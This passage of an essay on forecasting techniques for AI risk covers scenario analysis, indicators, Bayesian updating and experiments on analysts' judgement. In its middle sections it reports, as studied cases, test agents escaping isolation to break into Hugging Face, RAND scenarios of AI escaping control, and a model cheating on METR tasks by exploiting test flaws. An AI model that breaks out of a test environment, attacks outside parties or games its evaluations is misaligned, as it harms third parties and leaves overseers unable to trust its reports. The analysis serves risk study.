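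She then sets out how the event could happen. An employee with access might copy the files, a foreign intelligence service might get in through a supplier, or a criminal group might exploit a hurried move to a new data centre. Layoffs could prompt the employee to act, and a crisis over Taiwan could prompt the intelligence service. Signs would include unexplained large transfers of data and attempts to recruit the company's staff. Rules that stop any one person from copying the files alone would make theft by an employee much harder.

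The analysis describes the consequences before the paths in order to persuade. A sceptical reader who started with the paths would stop at the first step they found doubtful and never learn why the event matters. But starting with the consequences has a drawback, since a sufficiently terrible outcome can make any path seem worth worrying about. The technique also has no rule for choosing among the many possible unlikely disasters, and analysts will often pick one that already worries them.

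### Preparing without stating a likelihood

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd make the opening argument of a high-impact/low-probability analysis in their 2025 RAND paper on the "five hard national security problems" that AGI poses. As in their other RAND paper, they ask the government to prepare for AGI but don't forecast when it will arrive. They also don't call AGI unlikely, so the paper is not a pure example of the technique.

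SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), the summary of a talk Mitre gave to a research programme linked to the US Defense Department, lists the five problems. AGI might give a country a "wonder weapon", such as far better cyberattack tools or a way to predict accurately how complex situations will turn out. It could shift power between countries, particularly towards the first to adopt it. It could guide people without expertise through making weapons of mass destruction. AI systems might act on their own in ways that depart from their purpose. The race to build AGI could also cause instability and miscalculation. Mitre acknowledged that neither AGI nor such wonder weapons exist yet.

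This reasoning works well against complacency. Even if someone is right that AGI probably won't arrive this decade, preparing for it may be sensible, just as people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

But the decision still depends on a probability, even if nobody states one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a programme to prevent AI-assisted biological attacks costs $2 billion and would save $100 billion if an attempt occurred. It is worth paying for if the chance of an attempt is above 2%. A reader can support the programme whether he thinks the chance is 5% or 30%, but not if he thinks it is one in a thousand. Mitre and Predd's argument avoids disputes about likelihood only when preparation costs little compared with the harm.

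SMA records Mitre's warning that progress on one problem can make another worse. Suppose the same programme involves secret research that rivals mistake for work on weapons, and that this raises the chance of a $500 billion crisis by one percentage point. That adds $5 billion to the programme's expected cost, so the chance of an attempt must now exceed 7% to justify it. When problems interact like this, an official can't just prepare for all five. He has to judge which is more likely, which he could postpone under the original argument.

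### Looking back from July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, and that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored.

Analyses written in 2025 had named events of this general type, but the details differ.

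| Analysis | What it named | How July 2026 differed |
|---|---|---|
| Mitre and Predd's five problems | AI that acts on its own and departs from its purpose | They were writing about AGI, and nobody had to agree that these agents were AGI |
| *The AGI Coup*, one of RAND's eight scenarios | AI systems that cooperate and escape human control | The agents broke into a company and did not take power from governments |
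| Robot Insurgency | A cyberattack by rogue AI agents, with a dispute over who was responsible | The attack was not worldwide, and it began in a developer's own test |

The scenario in *The AGI Coup* depended on AI systems cooperating on a scale no experiment had shown. Hundreds of agents worked together in the July attack, which makes that assumption much less speculative than it was when RAND published the scenario, but doesn't establish that AI systems could overthrow a government.

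These descriptions lack a starting point. A security official who took Robot Insurgency seriously might have prepared to identify attackers and repair infrastructure, but would have had less reason to ask how well AI companies isolate the machines on which they test hacking skills. An analyst who carried the technique through and listed where rogue agents could come from might well have included a company's own tests. Mapping the paths to an event is harder than naming it, but in this case officials would have learned from the path what to fix.

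A match found after the event is weak evidence of foresight, because analysts who name enough events will be right about some of them. Suppose each of RAND's nine scenarios had a 10% chance of being followed within a year by something roughly like it. If the chances were independent, the probability of at least one match would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. A fairer check would set in advance how close a match must be and count the named events that didn't happen as well as those that did.

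### The arithmetic of paths

A 2025 analysis could have contained the following path, which is easy to write with hindsight. A developer tests a large group of agents on hacking. A flaw in the isolation lets them reach the internet. Some agents find a reason to attack an outside company, others join in, and nobody stops them in time. Suppose the analyst gives each step a 50% chance, assuming that the steps before it have happened. The chance of the whole path is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

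The 3% estimate covers only one way for AI agents to break into a company. If the analyst finds ten independent, equally likely paths, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − (1 − 0.03125)¹⁰, or about 27%. On Directive 203's scale, the single path has "almost no chance" of happening, while the event is "unlikely".

The result is extremely sensitive to the guesses.

| Chance of each step | One path of five steps | At least one of ten independent paths |
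|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 10% |
| 50% | 3% | 27% |
| 60% | 8% | 55% |
| 70% | 17% | 84% |

Few people could say whether a step has a 40% or a 60% chance, yet that difference raises the event's probability from 10% to 55%. Anyone who uses such a calculation to prove that an event is likely or unlikely is mostly restating their guesses about the steps.

The 27% figure is also correct only if the ten paths are independent. If all ten need the same flaw in the isolation, that step happens or fails for all of them together, and the chance falls to 24%. If they share three of their five steps, it falls to 12%. If they are really one path told ten ways, it goes back to 3%. A team that brainstorms many similar stories and treats them as independent can therefore make an event look far more likely than it should.

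Lists of paths can also have the opposite fault and understate an event's probability, because nobody can list every path. If the guesses about the steps were right, the total probability of the listed paths would be a minimum.

Even so, the list is useful, because some of its lessons hold even when the guessed probabilities are wrong. A path can be no more likely than its least likely step, so if an analyst is confident that one step has at most a 5% chance, the whole path has at most a 5% chance, however plausible the other steps are. The list also helps show where to act, because some steps are shared by several paths. When ten independent paths lead to the event, blocking one of them completely lowers the chance of the event only from 27% to 25%. When all ten depend on the same flaw in test isolation, halving the chance of that flaw halves the chance of the event, from 24% to 12%. This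 holds whether the true figures are somewhat higher or lower, so an AI company could decide to isolate its tests better without agreeing on the total probability.

The length of the period matters in the same way as the number of paths. In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of his book, Heuer warned that an event with a 5% chance in the coming month might have a 60% chance over a year. He got 60% by adding 5% twelve times, which is right if each 5% is today's estimate of the chance that the event will happen in that particular month. If the risk is instead 5% in every month that begins without the event having happened, the chance over a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. His warning holds with either figure, because an official who reads "very unlikely this month" may put off preparing for something that has a roughly even chance of happening within the year.

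### Why a detailed story feels likely

People often judge how likely a story is by roughly averaging the probabilities of its events instead of multiplying them. Heuer gave the example of a story with three events, each 70% likely, which has about a 34% chance of happening in full. Adding a fourth event at 70% reduces that to 24%, but the story still feels 70% likely to someone who averages.

Averaging the steps' probabilities makes a more detailed story seem more likely, when it should seem less likely. Suppose the analyst adds a sixth step to the five-step path, journalists reporting the break-in within a week, and gives it a 90% chance. The average rises from 50% to 57%, but the chance of the whole path happening falls from 3.1% to 2.8%.

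Another shortcut Heuer described is to think as though probable events have already happened. In what-if analysis, the analyst does this deliberately. Supposing the event has happened helps her think about its causes, but it also makes the event feel more likely afterward.

People also judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it, and writing a detailed scenario makes the event easier to picture. Heuer reported that CIA analysts who used such techniques usually ended up taking the "unlikely" scenario a little more seriously, and psychologists have found a similar effect in experiments.

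He did not treat this as entirely a fault, and it isn't always one. Before the Soviet Union broke up, he noted, people found its end hard to imagine because nothing in the previous 50 years resembled it. An analyst who started at 0.1% for lack of imagination and moved to 3% after mapping the paths may have corrected a real error, while one who moved from 3% to 30% because she spent a week on a vivid story may have introduced one. The change alone doesn't show which happened. The analyst can at least record her estimate before she begins, then afterward estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply them. If the product is far below her new intuitive estimate, the story has probably persuaded her more than the evidence has.

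### Asking for surprises

When analysts pick an event or an extreme value, the wording of the request affects how extreme their choices are. Derbyshire and his colleagues found in an experiment that people treat "plausible" much like "probable". The same experiment tested whether the word "surprising" would stretch people's thinking further.

The researchers recruited 264 people with university degrees through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid each £3 for about 20 minutes. After brief training, the participants studied diagrams, some simple and others complex, of the causes behind monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median UK house price. They saw the August 2021 figures (2,989 deaths and £264,244), then gave a high and a low value for a month in 2022. One group had to give "surprising" values, another "plausible" values and a third "probable" values.

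The table shows the average gap between people's high and low values, combining the simple and complex diagrams with equal weight.

| Word in the request | House price | Monthly deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £193,000 | 25,000 |
| Plausible | £91,000 | 7,400 |
| Probable | £76,000 | 5,100 |

The word "surprising" roughly doubled the range of house prices compared with "plausible". The result for deaths is less certain. In one group, the average gap was about 40,000, with a standard deviation of 124,000, so a few people must have given enormous numbers. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the direction they had predicted. For deaths, they report a 3% chance of a difference this large between "surprising" and "plausible" if the wording had no effect. A two-sided test would give about 6%, above the usual 5% limit.

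The complexity of the diagrams made no detectable difference, though the researchers had expected people to see more uncertainty when more causes were at work. A single word in the instructions had a larger effect. This suggests that adding boxes and arrows to a path won't by itself lead an analyst to consider more extreme outcomes.

The experiment measured how widely people spread their estimates, not how accurate they were. The Office for National Statistics put the average British house price at about £296,000 in August 2022. Even among people asked for "probable" values, the high estimates averaged £299,000 with the simple diagram and £316,000 with the complex one, so a typical range from that group would have covered the outcome. The wider range might have been useful in a crash, but it would have been needlessly wide in a calmer year. Participants asked for a surprising figure could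 also give one without changing what they expected.

The participants also worked alone and online, whereas real scenario exercises bring experts together for days. Derbyshire and his colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing the idea in full exercises. Meanwhile, the change takes no extra effort to try. An analyst building a cone for AI progress could ask colleagues for a doubling time that would surprise them instead of a plausible one. A team starting a high-impact/low-probability analysis could ask each member for an event that would surprise the whole office, before anyone suggests the usual ones.

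### Separating the storytellers from the people who set the odds

If writing a story makes its author think it more likely, someone else should estimate its probability. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose this for catastrophes caused by frontier AI. One team writes detailed accounts of disasters that have never happened. Insurance underwriters, who price risk professionally, then estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers receive the combined results, and the cycle repeats. The two groups should stay independent.

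The idea borrows from terrorism insurance. In 2024 the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The request specified the street corner, the hour, the weight of explosive and the direction of the wind. Nothing like it had happened, but with these details insurers could work out which of their customers would be affected. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to produce scenarios like this for AI routinely.

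They argue that the main difficulty with AI is thinking of the possible events, which has to happen before anyone can estimate their odds. They sort catastrophes into those no one has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have occurred. Each round of writing about possible catastrophes moves some from the first group to the second. An insurer who infers future risks from past experience alone makes a mistake they call the Lucretius problem.

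They start from a standard insurance model, in which total losses up to time *t* are

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes by time *t*, and each Z is the loss from one of them. If catastrophes arrive at an average rate of *r* per year and the average loss is *m*, the expected loss over *t* years is *r* × *t* × *m*. Before the first catastrophe, someone who looks only at history will set *r* to zero and expect no losses. Suppose the writers describe ten different disasters, each costing $20 billion, and the underwriters give each a 3% chance over the next five years. The expected loss is then 10 × 0.03 × $20 billion, or $6 billion. If the writers, absorbed in their own stories, had put each chance at 10%, the expected loss would have been $20 billion. Carpenter and colleagues therefore expect their process to restrain alarm as well as complacency.

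Their support for keeping the groups apart comes from a mathematical model, not from a trial with real writers and underwriters. The separation removes one clear source of bias, an author's attachment to her own story, but the underwriters still have to read the story and may be swayed by it. Carpenter and colleagues recommend "thick" narratives, rich in causes and in measures that might limit the damage. An underwriter needs that detail to estimate losses, but according to Heuer it also makes a story feel likely. Underwriters may have better habits with numbers, but they have no more past AI catastrophes to count than anyone else, so their estimates are still opinions.

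A sponsor could test how much the detail misleads underwriters by giving some of them the full story and others a two-line version that leaves out most of the steps. The full story can't be more likely than the short version, because everything in the short version also happens in the full one. If the underwriters who read the full story still gave it a higher probability, the sponsor would know that the storytelling had affected the price. The underwriters could then estimate the probability of each step, one at a time, before reading the whole story, and use the full account only to work out the damage.

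## Naming indicators and attaching probabilities

A set of futures starts to go out of date as soon as the analyst finishes it. To keep it useful, she turns each future's signposts into indicators, which are events described precisely enough for someone else to check whether they have happened. According to *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), analysts monitor rival states to give policymakers as much time as possible to prepare a response. Even a reliable sign gives them no time if it appears only on the day of the event.

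### From a story to a watch list

*Runaway leader*, one of the four futures for 2028, had the signpost "a developer stops releasing its best models but keeps buying chips". Two people could easily disagree about whether that has happened. A usable version names the companies, a quantity, a source and a date, as in "By the end of 2027, one of the three developers with the best scores on a named test has released no new leading model for nine months, while its published spending on computers has risen."

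The analyst then checks whether the sign separates this future from the others. For each future, she estimates how likely the sign would be if that future were on its way. Suppose she puts it at 60% in *Runaway leader*, 50% in *Crowded race* (where rivals hide their work from one another), 15% in *Steady lead* and 5% in *Common property*. The sign is four times as likely in *Runaway leader* as in *Steady lead*, so it helps to tell those two apart. But it is only 1.2 times as likely in *Runaway leader* as in *Crowded race*, so she needs another indicator for that pair, such as the gap between the best American and foreign test scores. She should also consider other causes of the sign. A company might hold a model back because it failed a safety test, which could happen in any of the four futures.

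These are called likelihood ratios. A ratio close to 1 means the sign does little to tell two futures apart, even if it makes headlines. The analyst should write her estimates down before the event, because afterwards it is easy to decide that the event fits the future she already expected. For the same reason, the reviewer should be someone other than the author of the futures.

Like key assumptions, indicators for AI need checking more than once a year. A briefing paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), written for a meeting in September 2025, put the leading systems' time horizon at just over two hours, doubling every seven months. At that rate it would have reached three to four hours by February 2026, when METR's figure was about 12. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for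 RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. They note that the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, needed two updates that year.

### One update by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(future | sign) = P(future) × P(sign | future) ÷ P(sign)

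Suppose an analyst divides the possible courses of AI progress to the end of 2028 into three. In the steady future, capability keeps growing at about its present rate. In the fast future, AI speeds up AI research and capability grows faster. In the stall, capability levels off. She gives them prior probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, respectively.

The indicator is a report by a leading company, before the end of 2027, that AI has caused a sustained twofold speed-up of its research. She gives this a 0.6 chance in the fast future and a 0.02 chance in a stall. In the steady future she gives it 0.2, because a company might exaggerate, or might need the speed-up just to keep progress going as research problems get harder. These numbers are illustrative.

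The overall chance of such a report is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.284. The fast future contributes 0.18 of that, so a report raises its probability from 0.3 to 0.18 ÷ 0.284, or about 0.63. If no report comes, the same calculation with the chances of no report (0.8, 0.4 and 0.98) lowers its probability to 0.12 ÷ 0.716, or about 0.17.

| Future | Prior | Chance of a report in this future | Probability after a report | Probability if no report comes |
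|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Fast | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Stall | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.27 |

The probability of the fast future falls all the way to 0.17 only once the deadline has passed. If a report were equally likely in each of four quarters, one quarter without a report would lower that probability only from 0.30 to 0.27. Most reviews should therefore produce small changes, and an analyst who makes a large one every quarter is probably overreacting.

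The result depends heavily on how much she trusts companies. If she thought the chance of a report in the steady future was 0.4 instead of 0.2, the probability of the fast future would rise only to 0.47. Sarma and colleagues warn that much of the evidence about AI's part in AI research comes from researchers at leading laboratories, who have an incentive to emphasise it, and that the companies own the data that could confirm it. People can also be sincerely wrong. In a METR trial, experienced programmers using AI tools from early 2025 took 19% longer over their work but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

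A second company's report would raise the probability of the fast future to about 0.84, but only if it were independent of the first. If the second company made its claim to avoid looking slower than its rival, the probability should stay close to 0.63.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure that resembles this indicator. Its post on measuring the pace of AI development reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure measures a share of the work, which doesn't directly give the speed-up. If that 26% took no time and the rest went at its old pace, research would run 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The true speed-up could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because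 AI-led work still takes time and people have to check it. So the analyst can't count this figure as the report she was waiting for, but such a steep rise in six months is a good reason to bring her next review forward.

Sarma and colleagues suggest a trigger closer to what Anthropic measured. They argue that planners should revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. This trigger is easier to observe than a speed-up, but it separates the futures less well. According to the same review, more automation may be needed just to maintain the present pace. The share could therefore pass 50% in the steady future too.

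### Record investment and other signs that fit every future

Some of the most widely reported facts about AI barely help an analyst tell one future from another. Suppose her indicator is another year of record spending on data centres. She might give it a 0.90 chance in the steady future, 0.95 in the fast one and 0.80 in a stall, because companies sign contracts years ahead and might keep spending for some time after progress slowed. If spending sets a record, her probability for the fast future rises only from 0.30 to 0.32.

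Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as a highly robust signal, but they state that their rating measures how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts any particular date. They also list reasons why spending is weak evidence about the future. The biggest investors often make the boldest claims about AGI, so their forecasts and budgets support each other. A company may also spend because it fears a rival will reach AGI first, or because few other investments look as attractive.

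Spending shows clearly that this AI boom is bigger than the last one. The most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade, and the largest technology companies now spend hundreds of times that in a single year. But spending doesn't help an official choose between the steady, fast and stalled futures, because all three start from the same boom.

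However, the absence of a sign can be strong evidence even when its presence is weak evidence. With the same numbers, a year without record spending would nearly double the probability of a stall, from 0.20 to 0.38, and halve the probability of the fast future, to 0.14. The analyst should keep investment on her list, but treat a year without record spending as a warning of a stall.

### An indicator that stopped working

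METR's time horizon was a less clear indicator for the cone of plausibility than it first looked, because different ways of scoring gave very different results. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the three doubling times implied clearly separate horizons of about 18, 24 and 31 hours by June. That month METR published a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated. A model cheats when it gets a pass without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a flaw in the test. Counting those runs as successes gives a longer horizon than counting them as failures.

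The lowest figure is below all three projections and would suggest that progress had stopped, while the other two are above all three. At a doubling time of four months, the gap between 11 and 270 hours equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not regard the figures as robust, and an analyst could have used them to support almost any view she already held.

Even without cheating, a reading taken after four months could not have separated the projections, because the highest June projection was only 1.7 times the lowest, while the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 2.3 times the central estimate. The check for discrimination should therefore cover the measuring instrument as well as the event. An analyst could have calculated in February that by the time the projections were far enough apart to distinguish, the horizons would be beyond the range that METR's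 tasks can measure.

Benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) fail in a similar way. Sarma and colleagues describe how MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, lost its value. When the test appeared in 2020, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts scored roughly 90%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and many later models reached the high 80s, too close together to rank. Some of these scores may be inflated. Researchers found that GPT-4 could correctly guess missing answer options 57% of the time, which raised the suspicion that it had seen the questions in training.

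The review itself shows how quickly such indicators age. Its table of indicators describes leading models as well below expert level on two harder tests, ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, but another chapter gives a score of roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2 for one model in February 2026. The review also recommends FrontierMath as a test designed to resist saturation far longer than most. By September its hardest tier was saturated, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

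Sarma and colleagues recommend a mixture of tests that lose their usefulness at different rates, including some whose questions nobody outside the testing organisation has seen. An analyst can apply the same idea to her list by giving each future at least two indicators from different sources. She should also fix the scoring rule in advance, including what counts as cheating, and drop an indicator once its result depends mostly on that rule.

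### What the RAND review and the Federation's meeting add

The RAND review is the broadest survey of the information an AGI warning system would need, and much of that information doesn't exist. No AGI forecast has come due, so nobody knows which AGI forecasters to trust. Outsiders have not systematically tested the influential models that predict AGI from trends in computing power. The field has no validated model of how quickly a new capability would change the economy, and no real-time indicators to give early warning of a sudden gain in capability.

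Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to record figures such as the share of code and experiments that AI agents produce, in a standard format that they could later give to regulators or trusted evaluators. They expect companies to hesitate, because the only company to publish such figures may attract regulation or help its competitors. They also recommend forecasting tournaments on events six to 24 months away. The tournaments would build a track record, although skill at such questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI.

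Their own indicators cover five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic effects, spending on computing power, and capabilities with security uses. For each, they state what progress would signal but not what a lack of progress would signal. The review largely assumes that present trends continue, and it mentions that progress could stagnate without developing that scenario. An analyst who adopted the list would therefore watch closely for rapid progress but hardly at all for a stall. She could correct this by adding indicators such as a much larger training run that brings little improvement on unfamiliar tasks.

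The review's method also calls for some caution. Language models wrote most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. It isn't a systematic review, and the researchers say the models may have shared blind spots. If the models learned from the published forecasts, they are a poor guide to what those forecasts leave out.

In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, brought about 80 people from government, industry and research to the US Capitol to discuss, among other things, which warning signs would matter. Its partner, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and paid for the work. The capabilities they emphasised were automating much of research and development, working autonomously over long periods, and contributing meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. They also wanted governments to monitor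 signs of increased bioweapons activity. They considered existing benchmarks poorly suited to measuring progress towards such thresholds.

These signs are closer than a test score to what an official needs to know, but they are not yet indicators. Nobody at the meeting specified how much research AI must automate, or how an outsider would learn that a foreign general had relied on an AI system's advice. Automation of research is the easiest to turn into an indicator, since companies have begun to publish figures. Bioweapons activity is the hardest to interpret because it could increase for reasons unrelated to AI, and by the time an agency detects it, the best time for a warning may have passed.

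Sarma and colleagues advise against treating indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. They observe that AI systems have passed professional examinations and exhausted tests meant to last for years without any single milestone changing policy much. They do recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, which is compatible with their other advice if the only automatic response is a review. For example, an agency might commit to reopening its plans within 30 days of an indicator appearing, without promising in advance what it will decide.

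### Should futures carry probabilities at all?

The update by Bayes' rule needed priors, and many people who write scenarios refuse to provide them. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper for the Washington think tank Brookings, describes the two positions as probabilistic thinking, which weighs each outcome by its likelihood, and possibilistic thinking, which concentrates on the consequences.

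One objection to probabilities is that people round small ones down to zero. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American agencies thought it highly unlikely that terrorists would use aircraft as weapons, so they did not act on warnings that this might happen. A second objection is that people can only attach a probability to an outcome they have already thought of, so the exercise keeps attention on familiar dangers. A third is that when nobody has the information to estimate a probability, people use mental shortcuts to produce one anyway. Montgomery and Nelson quote the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once gave a 90% chance that AI would match human abilities between 2005 and 2025, most likely in 2018. He later called the statement "complete gibberish" and asked where he had got the numbers.

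Scenarios without probabilities can still teach practical lessons. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack on the United States, showed that hospitals had no spare capacity and that federal and state authorities would clash. Those lessons held whether the chance of an attack was 5% or 0.1%. Sarma and colleagues similarly advise planners to prepare for plausible, serious scenarios, as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan, instead of debating precise probabilities.

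One argument for attaching probabilities is that without them, frightening scenarios make people treat a possibility as a likelihood, which psychologists call probability neglect. Montgomery and Nelson give the example of the "one percent doctrine", under which the American government was to treat a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty. They connect it with the hypervigilance over Iraq's weapons. Leaving out the numbers doesn't prevent anchoring either, since officials may still settle on one scenario and plan for it. In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one encouraged governments to keep weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely.

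Setting a budget also requires probabilities, as the example of the programme against biological attacks showed. Sarma and colleagues concede that the possibility of catastrophe can justify almost any spending on precautions if nobody asks how likely the catastrophe is.

The two sides are mostly talking about different stages of the work. The objections to probabilities are strongest while a group is still inventing futures, whereas the objections to omitting them apply once someone uses the finished set to decide on spending or issue warnings. A team can therefore write its futures without numbers and add probabilities afterwards.

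An analyst who still doesn't want to publish priors can publish only the likelihoods, such as the 0.2, 0.6 and 0.02 for the company's report, and let readers apply them to their own priors. Suppose a sceptical reader starts with 0.75 for the steady future, 0.05 for the fast one and 0.20 for a stall. One report would raise his probability for the fast future from 5% to 16%, and the analyst's from 30% to 63%, so their conclusions would still depend mainly on their priors. Three independent reports would raise the reader's to 64%. Indicators can therefore correct a mistaken prior, but only if both people agree on the likelihoods beforehand and the signs are independent. The likelihoods are also opinions, since there are no past cases of AGI to count, and Balakrishnan and colleagues consider even geopolitical crises too rare to supply much reliable data.

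### Making the probabilities add up

People who rate futures one at a time often give them too much probability in total. Suppose a group has four futures, of which exactly one must happen, and rates them 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25. The ratings add up to 1.30. If a programme would save $1 billion in each future, these ratings would give it an expected saving of $1.3 billion, which is impossible.

The simplest fix is to divide each rating by the total. This keeps the ratios between the ratings the same, so the most likely future is still 1.6 times as likely as the least likely.

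| Future | Rating | Rescaled to 1 | Rescaled, with 0.10 kept for "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Rescaling likelihoods to add up to 1 is only appropriate if the futures exclude one another. In the intelligence university's survey, the likelihoods for the four types of competition added up to 2.16, but an arms race between countries and monopolies among companies could easily exist together. Dividing by 2.16 would have hidden that overlap. Before rescaling, the group would have to redefine the types so that only one could hold, then ask for the ratings again.

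The futures must also cover every possibility, which four stories about AI almost certainly don't, so the last column reserves a share of the probability for futures that nobody has written. The size of that share is a guess, but leaving it out would set it to zero. The group can also watch for events that were unlikely in all four futures. If such events keep occurring, an unwritten future is becoming more probable, and the group should write it.

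Rescaling makes the numbers consistent, but only trials can establish whether rescaling, or averaging several people's numbers, makes them more accurate. A group should also look at the original ratings before discarding them. A total of 1.30 may mean that everyone rated the futures slightly too high, or that the member who wrote future C rated it far higher than anyone else did. Dividing by the total spreads that member's error across all four futures, while asking members to explain their ratings might remove it.

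## Experiments on whether the techniques improve judgement

Researchers have tested scenario writing, rescaling and averaging in trials where they could check the answers, but few of these trials tested the four techniques directly. The experiments on the cone of plausibility and on asking for surprises did not score accuracy. The closest evidence comes from experiments on scenario thinking in general, and most of the rest concerns a technique for choosing between explanations.

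### Scenarios that made forecasts worse

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported two experiments in which political experts worked through scenarios about the futures of Canada and Japan. The experts estimated the probabilities of a set of possible futures, considered how each might come about, and then estimated the probabilities again. According to Artner and colleagues' summary, developing the scenarios made their predictions less accurate.

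Tetlock's book is best known for comparing two kinds of thinker. Hedgehogs explain most events with one big theory, while foxes borrow from many theories and change their minds more easily. Foxes usually forecast better. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), called the scenario chapter "a fascinating exception". He noted that consultants sell scenario exercises as a way to reduce overconfidence.

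The foxes' open-mindedness worked against them. A hedgehog who was sure that Quebec would never leave Canada could dismiss a story in which it did. A fox would find something plausible in both that story and the opposite one, and raise the probability of both. But when only one of several futures can happen, raising the probability of one should lower the probability of the others.

The underlying error is the unpacking effect, in which people give the parts of an event more total probability than the whole. According to support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people judge how likely something is by the support they can find for it. "A leading AI model leaks" brings only a few possibilities to mind. "An employee steals it, a foreign service hacks the company, or a supplier exposes it" lists the possibilities for them, and each one attracts its own support.

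The effect can be large. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) cites two earlier experiments in which Mandel asked undergraduates about terrorism. On average, their estimates for attacks by al-Qaeda and for attacks by people unconnected with it added up to 2.4 times their estimate for terrorism as a whole. Scenario exercises combine this error with the one Heuer described, in which added detail makes a single story feel more likely. A group first divides the future into parts, then writes a detailed story about each.

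The table uses invented numbers to show how this changes a forecast. The error score is the sum of the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome (1 for the future that happened, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

| Forecast | Future A | Future B | Future C | Total | Error if A happens | Error if B happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exercise | 60% | 25% | 15% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.95 |
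| After the exercise | 65% | 45% | 35% | 145% | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| After, divided by the total | 45% | 31% | 24% | 100% | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Dividing each probability by the total makes them sum to 100%, but it leaves the forecaster less sure of A than she was at the start. Her forecast is therefore worse if A happens and better if B happens. Over many forecasts, the exercise helps people who were too sure of the future they thought most likely and harms people who weren't.

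### Experiments in which considering alternatives helped

This dependence on the starting point explains much of why other researchers found the opposite. Paul Schoemaker, who studies business decisions, reported in 1993 that working with scenarios reduced people's overconfidence. He argued that the method uses one bias against another. People find detailed stories too convincing, but they are also too sure of their first forecast, and a convincing story about a different outcome can make them less sure of that forecast.

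Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) ran three experiments in which participants explained either one or two hypothetical outcomes of an event. People who explained one outcome tended to think it more likely afterwards. Those who explained two were less biased, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first. An implausible second outcome, however, did not correct their judgement.

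*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) describes similar results for other versions of the method. In a 1984 study by Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston, people were less inclined to dismiss evidence against their views if they first imagined how they would have reacted if it had pointed the other way.

These experiments gave people much less to do than Tetlock's did. Explaining one more outcome weakens a person's attachment to the first, whereas developing a whole set of futures gives her several new stories to believe at once. The researchers also measured different things. A wider range for next year's sales shows that a person has become less confident, which is an improvement if her ranges used to be too narrow. But when she gives probabilities for several futures, she can become less confident about her favourite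 and still have the probabilities add up to more than 100%.

Training given in a forecasting tournament may offer a way to get the benefit without the error. *Better forecasting*, a set of course notes, describes the training, which took less than an hour a year over four years. Some forecasters learned probabilistic reasoning, and others learned to develop scenarios by exploring assumptions, identifying drivers and considering best and worst cases. The scenario course also taught that the probabilities of all the options must add up to 100%, the rule that Tetlock's foxes had broken. *Better forecasting* presents the training as a rare case in which teaching people to overcome biases improved their decisions, but it is describing both courses, so this doesn't establish how much the scenario course achieved by itself.

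### The analysis of competing hypotheses

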